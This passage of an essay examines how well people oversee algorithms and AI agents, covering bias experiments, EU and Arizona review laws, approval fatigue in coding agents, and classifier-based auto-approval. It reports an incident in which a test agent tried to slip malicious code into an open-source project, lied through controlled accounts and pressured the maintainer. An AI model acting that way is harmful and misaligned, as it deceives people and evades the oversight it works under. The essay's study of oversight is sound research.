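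Reviewers who reject some advice and accept the rest may be acting on prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define selective adherence as following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants.

Participants in the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. They overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, and did not follow it more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, members of the public were more likely to accept advice that fitted ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or a human expert.

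In the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. If so, this is evidence that distrust can work when people know which error to look for. But the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so training or a wish to give acceptable answers could also explain the result.

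A larger European experiment gave professionals a specific warning about discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

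The applicants were 528 members of the public whom researchers had earlier asked to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Human resources professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums correctly, and banking professionals earned more if the person they chose had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the AI gave each characteristic.

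The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They slightly favoured women without AI, lost this preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove their bias over nationality.

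These professionals rejected a great deal of advice, but like the reviewer with no sensitivity in the earlier example, they did not separate discriminatory recommendations from acceptable ones. Their choices partly reflected their own preferences, as Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

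The experiment was a demanding test of fairness, because the professionals were paid for choosing applicants who performed well but not for avoiding discrimination. The generic AI was also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91% compared with 85%. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, so even someone who took the warning seriously had a financial reason to accept the advice.

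But employers can create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

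### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU nevertheless requires human oversight by law. Its AI Act classes many uses of AI in education, recruitment and lending as high-risk, along with AI in products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems, known as providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

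The power to override or stop a system is valuable, because a teacher who notices a wrong mark cannot protect the student without the authority to change it. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but had trained to act quickly and trust the system. Article 14 does more to give overseers the power to intervene than to ensure that they recognise errors. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

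The requirement about awareness is even weaker. Even training about specific errors helped Skitka's students with false directives but not with events that the aid failed to report. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment knew that their AI might discriminate and followed it anyway. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, argues that telling people an AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training should show them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. She is developing such a course for teachers but has not yet reported whether it works.

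*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects the design and context that cause the bias, and that regulators will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A provider can include a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in an hour. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Its effect will depend on what regulators accept as support, since even a competent reviewer can check little in 30 seconds per case.

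Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes, as two people looking at the same blurred photograph often will. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do particular harm, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

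None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including education, recruitment and credit scoring.
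- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other high-risk systems already in use before the first two dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system without meeting Article 14.

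The same amendment relaxed a related rule on training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The stated reason for the change was that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. However, a reviewer who does not understand how a system fails is unlikely to make good use of the authority to override it.

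### What counts as human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

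Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk who approves every recommendation counts as human involvement, an organisation can avoid the rule by hiring one. European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

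SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that the lenders who used its scores made the decisions. In 2023 the court ruled (C-634/21) that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person approve the final decision therefore does not necessarily take it outside Article 22.

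The guidelines describe a reviewer's powers and conduct, which a regulator can check, but a review can follow the guidelines and still leave the error in place. A Greek teacher who looks at the checklist and changes a 5 to a 6 has the authority, the competence and all the relevant data, so the review is meaningful in the legal sense even though it leaves the student two points short.

Human involvement can reduce the legal protection of the person affected by a decision. Once a reviewer is meaningfully involved, Article 22 no longer applies, and that person loses its specific rights to obtain human intervention and contest the result. They may have other grounds for complaint, but a careful first review helps them more than a careless one only if it corrects mistakes.

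### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

Arizona has adopted a narrower rule for health insurance. Insurers there can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and doctors had complained that algorithms were producing such refusals. Arizona State Law Journal's *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (2026) reports that the governor signed House Bill 2175 on 12 May 2025, after legislators supported it almost unanimously.

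An Arizona law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually before the insurer denies a claim or directly denies advance approval for a treatment (Arizona Legislature, 2025, official summary). The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

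An earlier version of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned the use of AI to deny a claim on medical grounds. The enacted section on claims, published by the Arizona Legislature, does not mention AI, so it also covers recommendations from a nurse or an outside contractor. But it allows an insurer to have an AI recommend a denial as long as a medical director reviews it. The bill's sponsor told Fox News that the law ensures "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions. A doctor does make the final decision, but may see the computer's recommendation first.

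Supporters have some reason to expect doctors to notice bad denials. According to the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human*, Michael Dunn, a doctor on the association's board, thinks denials from insurers' algorithms are often obvious because they do not follow clinical logic. If he is right, a medical director should recognise many of them quickly, as intensive-care doctors recognised extreme doses. But Dunn was describing denials he had noticed, and a wrong denial that sounded clinically reasonable would not have stood out in the same way.

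Because the law applies only to denials, general distrust could be unusually useful. A medical director who overturned every doubtful denial would make the insurer pay for some unnecessary treatment, but few patients would go without care they needed. However, the medical director works for the insurer, and the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment prioritized their employers' interests even when they had doubts about fairness.

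The Greek experiment gives another reason for concern, because harsh marks were the ones that teachers corrected less when they came from an AI, and a denial is more like a harsh mark than a lenient one. However, marking an exercise is very different from judging a medical claim, and the AI label had only a small effect. The law is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed the number of wrongful denials.

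The law may also be hard to enforce. The section on claims sets no minimum review time and does not list the records that a medical director must read. A director who glances at a patient's notes and then accepts the AI's recommendation could claim not to have relied solely on it. A regulator could look for suspicious patterns, such as a director who confirms thousands of denials and overturns none, but good recommendations could produce the same pattern.

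### Whether review laws protect people or excuse the system

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify algorithms they should perhaps not use at all. When one of these algorithms does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

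The evidence supports a milder version of Green's first claim. People catch some errors and miss many others. The Parliament Magazine's article notes that child-welfare staff corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and the Greek teachers removed about half of the error in harsh marks. Green's argument still holds if politicians approve an algorithm because they expect reviewers to catch nearly all of its mistakes, and the reviewers catch only half.

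Whether review does more good than harm depends on what would happen without it. In Gaudeul's experiment, the generic AI strongly favoured men, and professionals followed it only weakly. Women would almost certainly have done worse if the AI had decided alone, so review looks useful by that comparison. But professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, so female applicants did worse with the AI and a reviewer than with no AI at all. Green worries that a promise of review persuades an organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, while a defender of review worries that the organisation would otherwise use the system with no reviewer.

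Human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of what makes a decision fair. One Greek teacher asked how to grade a girl who would be "married off at 12" if the school held her back. A marking system given only her answers could not take that into account. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But the same discretion also lets reviewers act on their prejudices, which harms some people.

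The strongest reply to Green is that appeals add evidence as well as doubt. An appeal brings in the person affected, who often has information that neither the algorithm nor the reviewer had, and who has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The Arizona House of Representatives lists several levels of review that health insurers must offer, including an external independent review. An outside reviewer does not share the medical director's incentive to save the insurer money. But appeals help only people who realise that a decision may be wrong and have the time and health to contest it.

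Review can also identify who was responsible. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that medical directors in Arizona no longer have to sign written denials of advance approval, but insurers must record which director was responsible. This record helps investigators trace a denial, but it can also support the blame-shifting that Green describes if they stop at a doctor who had hundreds of cases to review and never ask who chose the software or set the workload.

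A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may find nothing wrong with any single decision, even if the system consistently favours men. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the results of many decisions. That person needs the authority to suspend the system, even if they have not spotted any of the individual errors. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias, and the experts they consulted wanted this to include cases where a person had overridden the AI.

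Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review its case. The Parliament Magazine's article similarly proposes that the EU's AI Act should require tests of human oversight.

An agency could run such a test by adding cases with known errors to reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many errors they caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. Bainbridge objected to planned failures because operators would stop trusting the system, but that matters less for an official with time to check a file than for an operator running a chemical plant. A school authority that tested the Greek marking task this way would learn that its teachers corrected only about half of each harsh error. It could then test whether they did better when they marked the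 work before seeing any suggestion.

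## People who approve, refuse or obey the instructions of AI agents

An AI agent takes actions through software, such as editing files or running commands, and asks people for permission or help as it goes. A programmer who supervises an agent may have hundreds of decisions to review in a day, nearly all of them harmless, while a teacher who checks a suggested mark has only one. The programmer is usually also the person who wants the work finished.

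### Permission requests that people stop reading

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software for programmers. In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably routine, and a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

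But repeated requests also encourage complacency, because reading a command delays the work, approving it takes one key press, and the command is almost always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue. Unlike an operator who stops watching a display, the programmer still has to press a key each time, so the record of approvals will look the same whether or not the programmer read the commands.

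Many users switch off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow almost any command in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

Even a conscientious person would struggle to check every command when an agent issues many of them. If a programmer can spend 30 minutes a day on review, and reading a command properly takes 15 seconds, they can review at most 120 commands a day.

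| Actions in a day | Time for each action | Share the programmer can read properly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 seconds | 100% |
| 120 | 15 seconds | 100% |
| 300 | 6 seconds | 40% |
| 600 | 3 seconds | 20% |

A programmer who is asked to approve 600 actions, reads a random fifth of the requests and approves the rest unread will, on average, approve four out of five dangerous commands, even if they never misjudge a request they read. Distrusting the agent doesn't give the programmer more time to read. It can help them choose which requests to read, but only if the dangerous ones stand out at a glance.

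### One dangerous command in a working session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to measure how often people catch a dangerous request. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

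That last figure is hardly higher than the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users refuse. Fatigue or habit may not explain the whole fall, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start.

Treating the 3% as false alarms gives the testers an overall sensitivity (d') of about 0.8 and a threshold (c) of about +1.5, which strongly favours approving. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different people and some of the ordinary refusals were probably justified. They suggest that more distrust would have helped. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, testers would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands. But they would also have refused about 35% of the safe ones, and few programmers would put up with stopping an agent that often.

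Anthropic responded by having software do most of this checking. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans run by default in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, or about one in 20, so adding their checks to the classifier's would have stopped few more.

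Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The results don't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might have checked more carefully.

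Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when a change to a live system could do serious damage.

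### Plans, and what experienced programmers check

People are much less passive when an agent asks them to approve a plan rather than a single command. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so they don't show that people would notice a dangerous plan.

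Anthropic's figures don't separate experienced users from new ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. To save time, these developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

An agent's plan and tests are sensible things to check first when a person can read only a fifth of the commands. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a test catches only the faults its writer thought of. Experienced developers also relied too much on agents when working slightly outside their expertise, for example in a programming language new to them. Experience seems to change what people check, but this research doesn't establish that experienced developers catch more harmful actions.

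### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a person outside an AI test caught a serious attempt by one of the agents to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of the AI developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, states that the agent pressured the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

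The maintainer was unusually well placed to refuse. Anyone can read the code in an open-source project, so the maintainer could inspect the whole proposed change rather than a summary of it. The maintainer also had the authority to accept or reject the change, which could not enter the project without such approval. Unlike the Patriot crew, a maintainer who is unsure about a stranger's code can leave it for a week with little harm.

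SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the maintainer also had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned that the code was malicious. Two other accounts contradicted Demir, and he began to doubt his conclusion because he did not know that the agent controlled both. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons and also confirmed that the code was malicious.

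Demir almost gave up his suspicion after two confident replies, as many people in the experiments with false answers gave up theirs. He kept it because of a test whose result did not depend on anyone's arguments. But he was not suspicious of AI in particular. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* quotes him as saying that he thought he was dealing with a human, because it was "clearly lying". The case is therefore evidence that people can be vigilant towards a stranger with a questionable offer, as Mercier would expect, but weaker evidence about how they treat an assistant they use every day.

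One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers refuse. With one refusal in one attempt, a 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 3% to 100%. Nobody can tell from this case what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning, or what a busier one would have done. Outside a test, the known cases may also overrepresent refusals, because a public refusal leaves a record, while malicious code that a maintainer accepts may go unnoticed for a long time.

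AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs, and no evidence that they caused real-world harm. But it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who refused the code could keep it out of one project but could not stop the agent. AISI's staff stopped the agent after their security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system.

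### Unethical orders from an AI supervisor

Some companies already use software to give workers instructions, and a worker may be reluctant to disobey a system that also affects their pay. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) tested whether people follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor as readily as from a human one. In each of their four online experiments, which had about 1,700 participants in total, people followed the AI less.

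In the first experiment, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company that needed to save money. Each had to recommend a pay cut between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old child and a salary of $38,500. After making a first recommendation, they received an instruction from their supervisor, who was either a senior specialist named Alex Davie or a computer program named CompNet. The supervisor wrote that single parents were likely to be absent more often, and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. Participants then made a final recommendation.

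The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (instruction − first choice)

A value of 0 means the instruction had no effect, and 1 means the participant obeyed it fully. The table gives the averages as percentages.

| Experiment | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut | 31% | 24% |
| 2. Pay cut, with two kinds of AI | 37% | 27% (able to feel), 27% (unable to feel) |
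| 3. Pay cut, with two kinds of human | 42% (thoughtful and caring), 26% (less so) | 27% |
| 4. Another participant's bonus | 40% | 29% |

The difference is modest in dollars. A participant in the first experiment who initially chose a $1,000 cut and then raised it by the average amount would end at about $1,980 with the human supervisor and $1,760 with the AI. The single parent would lose about $220 less under the AI, but still about $760 more than the participant first thought right.

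This is the most direct evidence that people resist a bad AI, but the design made resistance easy because the supervisor openly gave a discriminatory reason for the cut. Participants didn't have to become suspicious or work out what was wrong, so the experiment mostly tested whether they would act on an objection they already had. A biased system at a real company might give no reason for the $4,151 figure, or a respectable one.

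No participant received a fair instruction, so the experiment can't rule out that people might have followed CompNet less on any subject, even when it was right. That would be general algorithm aversion rather than an ability to recognise unethical orders. An experiment in which both supervisors gave some fair and some unfair instructions could distinguish the two. No group saw the figure without a supervisor either, so some of the movement may be anchoring on a number, as with the Greek teachers, rather than obedience.

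The researchers' explanation is that people see less of a mind in an AI, meaning less ability to plan and to feel. The evidence for this is mixed. In the third experiment, people followed the thoughtful and caring human more than the other human, as the explanation predicts. But in the second, describing the AI as able to feel and giving it a human voice made people see more of a mind in it without making them more obedient.

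Lanz and her colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have assumed a human boss knew something about Jamie Williams that justified the cut. If so, some of those who obeyed the human boss were giving that boss the benefit of the doubt, and those who resisted the AI were not necessarily more ethical.

The AI's power over the participants' careers was imaginary. The fourth experiment partly addresses this weakness, because its 320 participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus. The supervisor told them to give only 8 cents, on the grounds that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted. The gap between the two supervisors was at least as large as in the first experiment. But the sums were tiny, and the same team ran all four experiments, using similar instructions about a single parent and recruiting people through the same website.

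Other research gives reason to doubt that the result is general. Bigman and colleagues (2022) found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they do not think the algorithm is prejudiced. Someone who is less offended by an unfair order may be slower to refuse it. The volunteers who all followed an evacuation robot were given an instruction that was bad but not openly unethical.

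Each participant also dealt with the supervisor only once. Lanz and her colleagues note preliminary evidence that aversion to AI may fade with time. The testers who approved Claude Code's requests became less likely to refuse over a single session, but Claude Code was working for them, not supervising them. Neither result shows how an employee would respond to an AI supervisor's hundredth instruction if the first 99 had been reasonable.

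### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Long use might erode a person's skill as well as their vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about loss of skill to AI agents.

They argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than a person can follow, so the person relies on quick judgements and loses track of what the system is doing. They add that because the agent now does the work, the person gets less practice at it and in time becomes worse at recognising mistakes. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the beginning may never acquire that skill.

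Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not exist in the process plants Bainbridge wrote about. AI companies train their models partly on human feedback. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats those approvals as a sign of good work, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, making the next version harder to supervise.

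Anthropic's figures partly support this. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and users approve 97% of ordinary requests, so an approval is only slightly more likely when a command is safe. A company that learned from approvals alone would learn very little about safety. But Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, and the figures do not show that any company's agent has become harder to supervise in this way.

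Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that people who use AI lose skill. Studies link long use of AI with weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice abnormalities. Programmers have written that checking an agent's work is stultifying and that they feel distant from the code they are supposed to review. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence.

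This evidence supports the claim about attention better than the claim about skill. Most of it comes from people using AI as a tool, and writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure whether someone can spot a dangerous command. A direct test would follow supervisors of agents for months and measure whether they caught fewer planted errors than colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

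Habit and loss of skill also need different remedies. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% within a session, which is too fast for them to have forgotten how to read a command. A break might restore their attention, but it wouldn't help a programmer who has not written code unaided for two years. That programmer needs practice, which won't keep anyone alert through a long series of requests.

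Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both. They want developers of agents to make people record their own view before seeing the agent's, to ask them what assumption an important approval rests on, and to group related actions so that people can judge them together. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding sheer output. They also say that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from the approval.

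They also recommend testing overseers with planted errors, as Anthropic in effect did. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the staff it was meant to support.

Making people record their own view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in the earlier experiments. Extra questions would also burden someone who already answers hundreds. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want to save people's attention for decisions that need it and leave routine checks to software. If software passed only 30 of the 600 actions in the worked example to the programmer, they could spend a full minute on each but would risk omission errors.

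They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better-trained agents will make supervision unnecessary. They reply that laws and safety frameworks require supervision now, though that doesn't make it effective, and that training on human ratings works badly if the raters have stopped paying attention.

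In Anthropic's experiment, software blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 14%, so it may not be worth much effort to keep people good at reviewing commands. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that a company still needs people who understand the work well enough to notice when the software is failing, and that software able to block a destructive command can't necessarily determine whether the user wanted the task done that way. People seem willing to judge that themselves, since they reject 39% of plans. It may make more sense to protect their time and skill for reviewing plans, provided that something else checks whether the agent follows those plans.
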